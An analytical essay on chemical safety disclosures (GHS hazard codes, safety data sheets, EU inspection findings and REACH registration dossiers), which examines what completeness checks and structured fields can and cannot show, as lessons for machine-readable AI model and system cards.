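# What chemical and drug safety disclosures teach about machine-readable AI safety documentation

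## What a structured disclosure is and how to judge one

A structured disclosure is a report whose content a rule divides into fixed sections or fields. Examples include the nutrition table on a packet of biscuits and a listed company's annual accounts. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) traces the method in the United States back at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. It calls the method targeted transparency, in which a government compels companies or agencies to publish information in a standard format to reduce a particular risk. Such a law leaves the product on the market but obliges the maker to describe it. If the law works, it is because buyers, workers or investors then choose differently and makers notice.

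Suppliers of chemicals and drugs have been subject to rules of this kind for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence are newer to them, and their documents grew out of voluntary practice. The model card, a document describing an AI model's intended use, performance and limits, dates from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which suggested nine headings and a length of one or two pages. A system card is the longer report that a developer publishes with a major model, including its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and covers seven areas of evaluation, with most of the tests run by the company itself. The terms are not used consistently, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the same document a model card. Several groups now want versions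 that software can read. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for risk documents that people can query, compare and update as the system changes. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, argues for the same shift so that firms adopting AI can automate their risk management. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) recommends that developers publish JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a name, alongside the usual PDF, because headings now vary so much that comparing models is close to impossible.

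### One hazard in four forms

A laboratory tests a hypothetical degreasing solvent on rats and finds that its oral LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals, is 120 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The supplier can report this result in at least four ways.

| Form | What the supplier writes |
|---|---|
| A paragraph | This is a powerful product. Treat it with respect, keep it away from food and see a doctor if you swallow any. |
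| A paragraph under a required heading | *Toxicological information.* Animal studies show that the product is toxic by mouth. Swallowing it may cause serious illness. |
| A code | Hazard statement: H301 |
| A number with its unit and test method | LD50, oral, rat: 120 mg/kg body weight (95% confidence interval 80 to 190), OECD Test Guideline 425 |

Both paragraphs are free text, meaning that the filer chooses the wording. Anyone can read them without training, but the heading does little more than show readers where to look. One supplier may write "toxic" under it and another "harmful", and a buyer with both documents cannot tell whether the solvents differ or the suppliers just described the same hazard differently.

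H301 comes from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted terms or codes. This list is part of the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals. PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary* defines H301 as "Toxic if swallowed" and links it to the signal word "Danger" and a set of precautions, including not eating, drinking or smoking while using the product. The supplier picks the code, which determines the wording and precautions. Lists like this need updating. PubChem refers to seven editions since 2013 and still shows obsolete codes because suppliers continue to use them.

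The last row of the table consists of fields. A field is a named slot that takes one defined kind of entry, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list. This row has separate fields for the value, unit, species, route, interval and method, all of which matter when comparing two solvents. *Acute oral toxicity*, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's guidance on pesticide testing, gives the rat as the normal test animal and lists more than one acceptable method. One is the up-and-down procedure in OECD's *Test No. 425* (2022), which yields an LD50 with a confidence interval and allows a laboratory to place the substance in a GHS category.

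Anyone can work out the hazard code from the LD50. CSUDH's *GHS HAZCOM Chemical Hygiene Pocket Guide*, a university safety leaflet, lists the bands: an LD50 of up to 5 mg/kg is Category 1, from 5 to 50 is Category 2, from 50 to 300 is Category 3, and from 300 to 2,000 is Category 4. At 120 mg/kg, the solvent is in Category 3, so its code is H301. But nobody can work out the LD50 from the code, because H301 applies both to a solvent at 60 mg/kg and to one at 290, which is nearly five times less toxic. H300, "Fatal if swallowed", covers both Category 1 and Category 2.

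The code also leaves out uncertainty. If the laboratory had estimated 280 mg/kg, with an interval from 200 to 400, the label would still say "Danger", whereas an estimate of 310 would have led to "Harmful if swallowed" and the milder "Warning". A reader with only the code couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. But numbers on their own mainly help people who compare and check, not the person at risk. A worker with a rag and an open drum would learn little from "120 mg/kg" and much more from "Danger: toxic if swallowed".

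### Headings, entries and schemas

A disclosure format can prescribe a document's headings, the entries beneath them, or both. The difference is easy to miss because the documents look orderly either way. OSHA's *Safety Data Sheets (Mandatory)*, the US workplace safety regulator's rule for the sixteen-section sheet that accompanies hazardous chemicals, fixes the headings and subheadings but leaves the order within a section to the preparer. Under toxicological information, it requires "numerical measures of toxicity" but doesn't specify a unit, species or test method. Some entries are more tightly defined. Under hazard identification, the preparer must use the standard hazard statements, and one of the optional transport entries is a yes or no on whether the substance is a marine pollutant. Software could tabulate the marine pollutant entries across all suppliers, but while it could also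 collect the toxicity entries, it could not reliably compare them.

A format that specifies individual entries needs a schema, the formal description of which fields a document has and what each may contain. For the solvent's test result, a schema might require a positive number, a unit from a short list, a species, a route of exposure and the name of an accepted guideline. Software can use the schema to reject the word "low" in the number field, or a value without a unit, but it will not catch 1,200 typed in place of 120.

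A schema lets software find and compare a document's entries without interpreting prose, which is the kind of machine-readability needed to compare hazards. The US government's data *Glossary* uses the same wording as the U.S. Code, which requires that a computer can process the data "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". In *Definition of machine readability?*, Tauberer (2010) described a sliding scale from a PDF containing only a picture of a page, through PDFs with garbled or clean text, to a web page with tags for meaning. He added that whether a file counts as machine-readable depends on what a person wants from it. A clean PDF about the solvent is machine-readable for someone searching for the word "toxic", but not for someone who wants to rank ten thousand solvents by LD50.

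Language models have made prose far cheaper to interpret, which weakens the old case for fields. Mamirov and colleagues built a pipeline of language models that judged the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a system that drafts model cards from the files in a model's repository. Across 48 models, over half of the drafts were fully correct, and most of the remaining errors were minor. Tools like these can move a fact from a paragraph into a field, but they cannot recover one that the writer left out, such as the number 120, which appears in neither of the solvent's two paragraphs. The stronger argument for a required field is now that the filer must either commit to a value or leave a visible gap.

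### Completeness, accuracy and usefulness

A structured disclosure can be judged on its completeness (whether the required entries are present), accuracy (whether they are true) and usefulness (whether readers can and do act on them). Completeness is by far the easiest to measure, because a completeness check requires no knowledge of the chemicals described and software can run it on thousands of documents.

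Suppose the solvent's supplier fills in every field but enters an LD50 of 2,500 where the laboratory's report has 120, then uses the wrong number to derive the code H303, "May be harmful if swallowed". The unit is right and the code agrees with the number, so the document will pass any check that looks only at the document, but a worker who trusts it will handle a poison as if it were nearly harmless. The form looks the same whether the supplier lied or mistyped. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that standardization could go far enough to prevent misleading results.

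Suppose instead that the supplier correctly enters 120, but the employer keeps the document in a locked office. If a cleaner on the night shift pours some solvent into an empty drinks bottle, none of the document's accurate entries will reach the person about to make the mistake. A label with a skull and the words "do not drink" would do more good, even though it would fail almost any completeness check.

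An entry can be complete and true but contain almost no information. When a preparer finds no relevant information for a subheading, OSHA's rule requires a statement that no applicable information is available. For a solvent that nobody has tested, that statement is honest and better than a blank, which could mean, for example, that there is no hazard or that the preparer forgot to fill it in. But the cleaner learns nothing about the solvent from it, and it counts the same as a test result in a tally of completed subheadings.

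Failures of this sort are common. Fung, Graham and Weil's book *Full Disclosure* (2009) examined eighteen American and international policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. Labels on workplace chemicals could be accurate and still change little. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) judged that the duty to label hazardous substances had had little impact, in part because workers have few choices about where to work and limited power to change conditions there.

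Fung and colleagues also distinguish between a disclosure having effects and being effective. A shopper who reads the nutrition table and switches to biscuits with fewer calories but plenty of saturated fat has responded to the information without lowering her risk of heart disease. Counting readers, or even changed purchases, therefore does not show whether a disclosure was useful.

### From test to action

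Protecting people from a hazard takes four steps: testing, reporting, checking, and reading the report and acting on it. For the solvent, a laboratory doses the rats, the supplier fills in the document, an inspector compares the document with the laboratory's report, and an employer reads the document and buys gloves or a different solvent. A format directly governs only the reporting, so other rules have to cover the other steps. FAO's guidance, for instance, calls for an acute oral study of every pesticide except gases and highly volatile liquids, regardless of the format in which the results are reported.

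This chain differs slightly from the six-part "action cycle" that Fung and colleagues use. Their cycle starts with the disclosure rule and the new information, moves to the user's perception and action, and ends with the discloser's perception and response. It covers the later steps more fully, such as when a manufacturer sees sales fall and changes the recipe, but it openly assumes that the information is accurate. That assumption is tolerable when a public official produces the facts. But a toxicity figure, or a measurement of what an attacker can do with an AI model, does not exist until somebody pays for a test, and that somebody is often the seller. Testing and checking therefore need their own steps.

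Two of Fung and colleagues' cases show that a disclosure's format may contribute little to the outcome. Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display in their windows a grade of A, B or C, which an inspector derives from a 100-point checklist. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hygiene improved. The published disclosure is a single letter, but an inspector with no stake in the restaurant determines it, and diners see it before they sit down.

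American states that required hospitals to disclose medical errors had much less success, and better forms would not have solved the problem. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take a long investigation and expert judgment, so the raw facts were uncertain. Errors usually happen with few people present, so hardly anyone could verify a report. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and kept asking their doctors and families, and location and insurance often left them little choice of hospital.

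Based on such experience, Weil and colleagues advise policy-makers to use tools other than disclosure when experts have not agreed on a metric, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. Redesigning the template does not fix these weaknesses in testing, reading and checking.

A format can still influence the other steps indirectly. If the LD50 field is compulsory, a supplier has a reason to commission the test, and if there is a field for the method, an inspector can use it to identify which laboratory report to request. This influence can also do harm. Weil and colleagues warn that when the law requires hospitals to disclose some aspects of patient safety but not others, hospitals may let the unreported risks grow, or become reluctant to admit the patients most likely to worsen their reported results.

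## Safety data sheets for workplace chemicals

A safety data sheet is a document that suppliers of a hazardous chemical give to workplaces that use it. It covers the product's ingredients, the harm they can do, storage, protective equipment and what to do after a spill or a splash in the eye. Employers use the sheet to assess workplace risks and must let their workers see it. The United States required these sheets for more than 25 years before it prescribed a layout, so its experience might show what a layout adds.

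### From free layout to sixteen sections

In the United States, the duty to prepare safety data sheets comes from OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard of 1983. *An evaluation of engineered nanomaterial safety data sheets*, a study by Hodson, Eastlake and Herbers led by the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), gives 1985 as the year the duty began for manufacturers and importers. The original standard listed the subjects a sheet had to cover, such as hazardous ingredients, health effects and precautions, but let each supplier arrange them in any order. A nurse looking for first aid advice might therefore find it in a different place on each supplier's sheet.

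In 2012 OSHA revised its Hazard Communication Standard to match the GHS, the UN system for classifying chemicals. The revision renamed the "material safety data sheet" the "safety data sheet" and gave it sixteen sections in a fixed order. Sections 1 to 3 identify the product, its hazards and its ingredients. Sections 4 to 6 cover first aid, fires and spills, and Sections 7 and 8 cover handling, storage, exposure limits and protective equipment. Sections 9 to 11 describe physical properties, reactivity and toxicity. Sections 12 to 15, on the environment, disposal, transport and regulation, go beyond exposure at work, and OSHA does not require their content. Section 16 is for other information, including the revision date. Suppliers had until June 2015 to comply. OSHA amended the standard again in 2024, mainly to follow the seventh revision of the GHS, and is phasing in the changes through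 2028.

The European Union uses the same sixteen sections under REACH, its main chemicals law, but also prescribes the subsections. Since 2023 it has required more detail within them. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) lists additions including nanoscale forms of a substance, hormone-disrupting properties, acute toxicity estimates and a code that identifies the product's formula. New hazard classes, including endocrine disruptors, have applied to mixtures since 1 May 2026, and MSDS-Europe (2026), a vendor of data sheet services, warns that several sections may need changes as a result. *EU CLP Update* (Moseley, 2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed bringing EU classification closer to recent GHS revisions, so more changes may follow.

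Neither system requires sheets to be in a format that lets software compare them across suppliers. OSHA lets employers keep sheets electronically if workers can open them without delay, which a scanned PDF allows. A Dutch parliamentary paper on Officiële Bekendmakingen lists a mandatory digital format for safety data sheets among ideas for revising REACH. But the European Commission announced in April 2026 that it would not propose the revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* says the Commission can still make minor changes without the European Parliament and the Council, but it is unclear whether a compulsory digital format would count as minor.

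### From a test result to a hazard category

The classification in Section 2 is the most tightly controlled part of a sheet. The GHS groups hazards into classes, such as flammable liquids, skin corrosion and carcinogenicity, and divides most classes into categories, with Category 1 the most severe. Whoever classifies a chemical compares the available evidence with the criteria for each category. This takes expert judgment about human and animal studies for carcinogenicity, while a single number, the LD50, usually determines the category for acute oral toxicity.

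| Category | Oral LD50 (mg per kg of body weight) | Hazard statement | Value to use if only the category is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | H300, Fatal if swallowed | 0.5 |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | H300, Fatal if swallowed | 5 |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | H301, Toxic if swallowed | 100 |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | H302, Harmful if swallowed | 500 |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | H303, May be harmful if swallowed | 2,500 |

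The US and the EU have not adopted Category 5, so a product above 2,000 mg/kg needs no statement about acute oral toxicity there. The last column matters because most products are mixtures, and the supplier often has test results for the ingredients but none for the mixture. In that case the GHS provides a formula:

100 / ATE of the mixture = C₁/ATE₁ + C₂/ATE₂ + …

C is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture. ATE, the acute toxicity estimate, is the ingredient's LD50 if there is one and otherwise the value in the last column. The supplier leaves out ingredients not expected to be acutely toxic, such as water, then divides 100 by the sum on the right to get the mixture's ATE.

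An animal that swallows the mixture receives some fraction of the lethal dose of each ingredient. The formula finds the dose of the mixture at which those fractions add up to one, which assumes that the ingredients neither strengthen nor weaken each other's effects.

Suppose a cleaning product contains 30% of the degreasing solvent from the previous section (LD50 of 120 mg/kg), 20% of a second ingredient with an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg, and 50% water. The sum is 30/120 + 20/1,000 = 0.27. Dividing 100 by 0.27 gives about 370 mg/kg, which puts the product in Category 4, so its label carries "Warning" and "Harmful if swallowed".

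That result changes if the supplier buys both ingredients and receives only their hazard codes, because it then has to use 100 and 500 in place of the two LD50s. The sum becomes 0.34, the estimate falls to 294, and the same product moves into Category 3, "Toxic if swallowed". This is a practical reason why the EU requires acute toxicity estimates in the sheets.

Suppose an ingredient of unknown toxicity replaces some of the water. If it makes up 10% of the product or less, the supplier applies the formula as before, so the ingredient adds nothing to the sum and counts as harmless. Above 10%, the supplier subtracts the unknown percentage from the 100 at the top of the formula. At 20%, the result is 80/0.27, or 296, which puts the product in Category 3. The label must also give the percentage of ingredients with unknown acute toxicity.

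A reader may be unable to check the arithmetic, because suppliers often give concentrations as ranges. If this supplier wrote "25 to 50%" for the solvent, a reader using the upper end would get 229 and conclude that the Category 4 classification was wrong. ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019) says inspectors found sheets where the classification in Section 2 differed from the one calculated from the ranges in Section 3, because the supplier had used the real concentrations. The report recommends ranges whose upper ends give the same classification as the real concentrations.

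### What studies found before and after 2012

*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008), a review of research on the older sheets, screened 280 articles and kept 24, including laboratory analyses, site audits and surveys. Most of the studies of accuracy found sheets that left out some of the product's chemicals, including known carcinogens and serious sensitizers, which can cause allergies. Some omissions may have been lawful, since US rules let suppliers withhold the identity of trade-secret ingredients. The 24 studies covered more than 15 years and their methods differed too much to yield a single error rate, so they provide only a rough baseline for judging the 2012 layout.

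Hodson and colleagues examined whether the new layout had improved the sheets for engineered nanomaterials, materials made with particles of about 1 to 100 nanometres. In 2016 and 2017 they collected sheets from 86 manufacturers through search engines and two product databases, then discarded 19 for having no date. They scored eleven sections of each remaining sheet from 2 to 4 points, giving each sheet a total between 22 and 44. Of these 67 sheets, they rated 19 (28.4%) reliable, 24 (35.8%) good but reliant on generic advice, and 24 (35.8%) unreliable.

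They also assessed the same sheets on four questions. Does the sheet give numbers showing that the material is nanoscale? If it cites an exposure limit for the ordinary form of the material, does it discuss whether that limit protects people from the nanoscale form? Does it give toxicity data for the nanomaterial, or at least mention that its toxicity may differ? Does it recommend protective measures? Only two of the 67 sheets were satisfactory, which meant failing no more than one question. Seventeen failed all four. Only 10 sheets gave the particle size, although another 16 manufacturers had published it in a separate technical leaflet.

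Nearly two thirds of the sheets were good or better on the first scale, which measures whether each section contains sound information of the usual kind. The second scale measures whether the sheet deals with the property that makes the product unusual, and 3% were satisfactory on it. The scorers were also lenient about missing toxicology on the first scale. They gave two sheets 43 out of 44 without any toxicological information, because they took into account that US law does not require tests.

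The study shows that many sheets were poor after the 2012 rule, but it is weak evidence about whether the rule made them better or worse. An earlier NIOSH review found sufficient information in 17% to 33% of nanomaterial sheets from 2007 to 2011, depending on the years, compared with 3% in this study. That drop may not reflect a real decline, because Hodson and colleagues did not follow individual products across the change or apply their 44-point scale to older sheets. Their sample also depended on what manufacturers had put online. It included sheets dated from 2012 onwards, some of which may have come out before the 2015 deadline and followed the old rules.

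The paper also describes a study in which Nayar and colleagues compared 200 sheets, most of them unrelated to nanomaterials, from 89 suppliers to the aerospace industry. They scored five sections of each sheet and found no statistical difference between sheets from before and after 2010. Health hazard information was good or acceptable on 58% of the sheets, and safety hazard information on 50%. The study cannot test the effect of the American reform because it divides the sheets at a date two years before the reform.

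### Borrowed data and missing tests

Nanoscale particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones do not, and some carbon nanotubes promote lung scarring and lung cancer. NIOSH therefore recommends a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes and nanofibres. Hodson and colleagues found this limit on 3 of the 13 sheets for products containing nanotubes or nanofibres. Seven of the 24 sheets for carbon-based nanomaterials listed OSHA's limit for graphite. That limit is 5 milligrams per cubic metre for synthetic graphite dust fine enough to reach the deep lung, which is 5,000 times the NIOSH recommendation for nanotubes. Similarly, none of the three sheets for titanium dioxide listed the NIOSH limit for the nanoscale form, and two listed the one for the bulk material.

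These entries would pass a completeness check, and the graphite limit they list is correct for graphite. Preparers probably list it because they look up a material by its chemical name, which does not indicate particle size. The entry may be worse than a blank, because an employer who measures the air and compares the result with the graphite limit will conclude that the workshop is safe.

Rules have since become more specific about particles, and OSHA's 2024 amendments added particle characteristics to Section 9. Early European results suggest that suppliers take time to provide the information a new entry requires. In 2023, the first year the EU required details of nanoforms, inspectors found those details missing or insufficient on 67% of the sheets that needed them, according to ECHA.

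The other failure is in the US standard itself, which requires suppliers to disclose known hazards but includes "no requirement for testing chemicals". If nobody has studied whether a product causes cancer, its supplier can lawfully write that no data are available. The lowest-scoring sheet in the NIOSH study, for a nanomaterial solution, combined "no data available" with "respiratory protection not required". Even if there were no data, that would not show that respiratory protection was unnecessary.

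Requiring suppliers to disclose hazards but not to test for them also discourages testing. A company that tests its solvent and finds an LD50 of 120 must print "Danger" on the label. A competitor that hasn't tested an equally toxic solvent may have nothing to report, so its sheet will look more reassuring. OSHA limits this advantage by requiring suppliers to consider existing evidence and to classify untested mixtures from their ingredients, but neither requirement produces data on a substance nobody has studied.

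EU law requires companies to supply test data when they register a substance, and the sheets use those data. It is also stricter about gaps on the sheet. A supplier who has no information about a property, or considers it inapplicable, must say why, but many do not. ECHA reports that inspectors commented on the ecological section of 65 sheets, and 30 of these had subsections that were blank or contained only "No data" or a similar phrase. In seven cases the data were missing even though the supplier had listed ingredients classified as hazardous to aquatic life. "No data" without a reason could mean that nobody ran a test, that the supplier did not look for one, or that the software inserted a default.

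### Inspections in the European Union

European inspectors have checked far more sheets than any researcher has. ECHA hosts a forum of national enforcement authorities that coordinates inspection rounds across Europe. The figures below come from ECHA's *Final report of the first coordinated REACH enforcement project* (2012), *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* (2013) and *REF-6 Project Report* (2019), and, for the latest round, from an episode of its podcast.

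| Inspections | Sheets or products | What inspectors checked | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 7,049 sheets | Language, date and the sixteen headings | 17% |
| 2011–2012 | About 4,500 sheets | Content of Sections 1, 2, 3, 8 and 15 | 52% |
| 2018 | 3,391 mixtures | Classification, and content of Sections 2, 3, 9, 11, 12 and 16 | 33% |
| 2023 | Over 2,500 sheets | The new requirements and the quality of the content | 35% |

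The first round tested very little, so the table does not show that compliance collapsed afterwards and then partly recovered. A sheet passed if it was in the right language and had a date and sixteen headings, regardless of what was written under them. Earlier inspections had looked at content in more detail, and ECHA warned in a footnote that its 17% could not count as an improvement on them.

The 2013 report's summary describes the 52% as a share of sheets, but its table of violations counts companies, 580 out of 1,112. ECHA (2012) had also presented the preliminary result as a share of companies. Inspectors checked about four sheets per company, so a company had several chances to fail. Depending on the section, they found defects on 11% to 18% of sheets. The share of sheets with any defect could therefore be anywhere from about 18%, if the same sheets failed in every section, to about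 68%, if no sheet failed in more than one. The published numbers are not enough to tell which is closer. ECHA nevertheless later compared the 52% with the 33% and the 35% as if it were a rate for sheets.

Those two figures are also hard to compare. The 2018 round covered only mixtures and excluded some that were difficult to classify. The 2023 round concentrated on requirements that had just come into force and counted sheets that suppliers had failed to provide at all. Stricter checks can raise the failure rate even while the sheets improve. Each country also chose which companies to visit, and ECHA cautions in the 2019 report that its results may not represent the market.

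Some narrower comparisons are more reliable, and they mostly concern form. Between the first two rounds, the share of companies with the required sheets on hand rose from 87% to 97%, and compliance with the rules on language and headings rose from 81% to 86%. Even these comparisons involve different kinds of companies, because the second round focused on firms that mix chemicals. By 2023, suppliers provided the sheet in 96% of cases, and only 13% of sheets lacked some of the required elements and subsections. Problems with content were more common, with incorrect or implausible information on 27% of sheets.

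The authority believes that quality has improved, a conclusion drawn in the 2019 report by comparing its 33% with the earlier results. On ECHA's podcast, Abdulqadir Mohamad Suleiman, who chaired the working group for the 2023 round, also saw an improving trend and attributed it mostly to REACH's harmonised requirements, along with efforts by industry. But he advised taking the figures "with a pinch of salt" because the rounds had examined different things under changing rules. His colleague Maciej Baranski agreed about the trend and added that inspectors keep finding the same problems they found decades ago, such as wrong classifications and incomplete exposure controls. Their view deserves some weight, since inspectors see many sheets that never enter the statistics. But the percentages alone are not enough to confirm the improvement or to separate the effect of the format from that of enforcement.

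Enforcement has been mild. In the 2011–2012 round, inspectors found 789 companies in breach of some part of chemicals law. They gave advice to 548 of them and fined eight.

A smaller exercise gives a better idea of how sheets fail. For ECHA's 2019 review, inspectors in 12 countries assessed 197 sheets and recorded whether each faulty entry was missing or merely inadequate. The sample may overstate the problem, because the project's purpose was to collect deficiencies, but the split between the two kinds of fault is informative:

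| Entry | Sheets checked | Missing | Present but inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of a mixture | 181 | 23 | 48 |
| Precautions for safe handling | 81 | 2 | 28 |
| Personal protective equipment | 169 | 19 | 66 |
| Recommended monitoring procedures | 133 | 112 | 3 |

A search for blanks would have caught nearly all the faults in the monitoring entry, although some of those blanks may only mean that no monitoring was needed. It would have missed most of the faults in the other three, including 66 of the 85 bad entries for protective equipment. Inspectors complained about vague phrases such as "use sufficient ventilation" and about glove advice that left out the material and thickness.

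Software contributes to these faults and could prevent some of them. Many suppliers compile sheets from templates and standard phrases. Some sheets gave another country's exposure limits, apparently because someone had translated the text without replacing the national values. The review recommends that sheet software check the toxicity data in Section 11 against the classification in Section 2 and the ingredients in Section 3. This would catch contradictions, including some that a reader could not find by looking at any one section.

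### Whether workers read and understand the sheets

Workers may have a legal right to see a safety data sheet but be unable to get it in practice. ECHA reported that in the 2011–2012 round, workers formally had access to the relevant information in 93% of the cases inspectors checked, but the figure fell to 79% when inspectors looked more closely at what happened on site. Inspectors also confirmed that about 69% of 664 companies had put the recommended protective measures in place. Many employers therefore protect their workers in the ways the sheets describe, though some would have provided ventilation and gloves without them.

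The evidence on comprehension is older. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* found that complex language and poor presentation were consistently associated with low understanding among workers, and that awareness and use of the sheets were inadequate in the workplaces studied. It described the problems as serious enough for governments to reconsider how suppliers write the sheets and how regulators monitor them. The sixteen fixed sections partly address the presentation problem, since a trained reader now knows where to find first aid information, but they do little for a worker who does not understand the terms.

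The sheets may have become harder to read as regulators added to them. Tony Musu of the European Trade Union Institute said on ECHA's podcast that they are more complex than before REACH and that workers need training to use them. A representative of small businesses said on the same podcast that extended sheets, which attach detailed scenarios for safe use, are "a bit too complicated". ECHA now advises suppliers to tailor each sheet to its recipients' uses and leave out information the recipients do not need.

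TNO (2022), the Dutch applied research organisation, concluded that experts in large companies can work with complex technical documents. For smaller firms, it recommended additional, shorter information with icons, less jargon and advice suited to the workplace. It also wanted the people responsible for safety in those firms to have enough training to apply the measures or recognise when to hire an expert.

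## Registration dossiers at the European Chemicals Agency

Before a company makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year in the European Union, it must send ECHA a registration dossier, a structured file on the substance's properties, hazards and uses. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR, 2018) sums up the rule as "no data, no market". Errors in these dossiers can carry over into safety data sheets.

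The dossiers are a stronger test than safety data sheets of what a format can do. All companies file in the same software format, and ECHA can refuse to register a substance if the dossier is incomplete. REACH also requires companies to supply test results or justify leaving them out.

### What a company has to file

Suppose a company makes 1,500 tonnes a year of the degreasing solvent from the earlier sections. REACH has four tonnage levels, and a company must meet the requirements for its own level and all lower ones. The table gives examples of these requirements. Its counts of substances at each level in July 2022 come from ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023).

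| Tonnes a year | Examples of what this level adds | Substances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Acute oral toxicity, skin and eye irritation, a first test for mutations | 4,901 |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day repeated-dose study, a chemical safety report | 2,857 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day repeated-dose study, effects on unborn young in one species | 2,346 |
| Over 1,000 | Effects on unborn young in a second species, a full study of reproduction | 2,335 |

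At 1,500 tonnes, the company needs everything in the table. Before commissioning the long animal studies that the top two levels add, it must submit a testing proposal to ECHA, which decides whether to allow them. In the meantime, the proposal takes the place of the results in the dossier.

Companies that make the same substance have to share data to avoid repeating animal tests. Usually one company, the lead registrant, files the test results and the others rely on them. According to ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2017), companies had registered 98% of substances jointly. Each company still submits its own dossier, so ECHA holds several dossiers for many substances.

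Companies prepare their dossiers in IUCLID, a database program ECHA maintains. IUCLID has a section for each endpoint, a property the law requires companies to investigate, such as acute oral toxicity. In that section, the solvent's maker creates a record for its rat study, enters the LD50 of 120 with its unit, selects the test guideline and identifies the material the laboratory tested.

If the company has no study for an endpoint, it can enter a data waiver, which is a stated reason for leaving out a required result. One lawful reason is that the test is technically impossible. The company can also submit substitute data, most commonly read-across, which uses results for a similar substance. Other substitutes are computer models that predict toxicity from chemical structure, and "weight of evidence", which combines several sources that would be too weak on their own. REACH encourages substitutes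 because it allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort.

Companies use waivers and substitutes more often than experiments. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026) gives ECHA's figures up to July 2025. Experiments accounted for 31.9%, read-across for 24.4%, waivers for 6.4%, weight of evidence for 3.2% and computer models for 2.7%. ChemRadar does not explain the remaining 31.4%. The share of experiments is lower for the expensive studies that high tonnages require. For substances above 100 tonnes, BfR found that companies had departed from the standard tests for about 70% of the endpoints it assessed.

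Software can easily count these choices because companies mark them in fields. It is harder to establish whether a waiver or a read-across is justified. If the solvent's maker uses a 90-day study of a related solvent, someone has to read the maker's argument that the two solvents are similar enough.

### The first deadline

Before submitting a dossier, the company can run IUCLID's Validation assistant, a tool that lists missing entries. ECHA then does its own completeness check. In *Updated completeness check*, a presentation from ECHA's registration directorate, Sanchez Saez (2015) explains that a dossier receives a registration number only if it contains all the required information. The agency set up this check in 2008 and left it unchanged until 2016, relying on automatic rules.

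The first big registration deadline, 1 December 2010, applied to substances above 1,000 tonnes a year and to the most hazardous ones (ChemistryViews). Companies submitted 20,723 dossiers for it. By March 2011, ECHA had granted registration numbers to 20,175 of them (97%) and rejected 26, while the other 522 were waiting for payment or further information (ECHA, 2011).

Of these dossiers, 15,366 arrived in the two months before the deadline, and ECHA had three months by law to check them, which meant about 170 a day, including weekends. ECHA could hardly have finished in time if toxicologists had needed to read the studies.

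### One compliant dossier out of 1,814

A few years later, in *REACH Compliance*, a study for the German Environment Agency, BfR scientists examined dossiers from the first registration period (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015). They began with 1,932 dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes, all from lead registrants or companies that had registered alone. They excluded 118, nearly all because the company had registered a whole category of substances together, which left 1,814.

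They examined eight endpoints in each dossier. Three concerned human health: genetic damage, the effects of repeated doses, and harm to reproduction or development. The other five covered the substance's biological breakdown, its non-biological breakdown, its build-up in living things, its toxicity to wildlife, and the amount that reaches the environment.

The team wrote a decision tree for each endpoint. In simplified form, the tree for repeated doses starts with the screener checking whether the dossier contains a study of the required type. If it does, and the laboratory tested the registered substance and followed an accepted guideline, the endpoint is "compliant". If the company has entered a waiver or substitute data instead, the endpoint is "complex", because the screening did not allow time to judge the justification. A testing proposal has its own category. If there is neither a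 suitable study nor any of these alternatives, the endpoint is "non-compliant".

A dossier was rated compliant only if all eight endpoints were compliant, and non-compliant if any endpoint was non-compliant. By this standard, only one dossier was compliant, while 58% were non-compliant and 42% were "complex".

Many of the faults were in entries that companies had filled in. In 26% to 33% of the non-compliant health endpoints, the laboratory had tested something other than the registered substance, and the company had given no good reason. In another 19% to 27%, the company had entered a study without reference to an acceptable guideline. Genetic damage had the highest non-compliance rate, at 28%. Springer and colleagues suggest that companies may have misunderstood the rules for this endpoint, which are complicated because the result of one test determines which test comes next.

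The way the team combined endpoints makes the overall result look worse than the individual ones. If each endpoint had only a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, 57% of dossiers would fail at least one of the eight. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach was very conservative, but argue that these were standard requirements for substances made in large volumes, in some cases hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year.

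The finding that only one dossier was compliant overall is even less informative, because a dossier that used read-across for reproduction or toxicity to wildlife could not be compliant, however good the justification. Only 5% of dossiers were compliant on reproduction and 4% on toxicity to wildlife, mainly because companies had used waivers or substitute data in place of the demanding studies these endpoints require.

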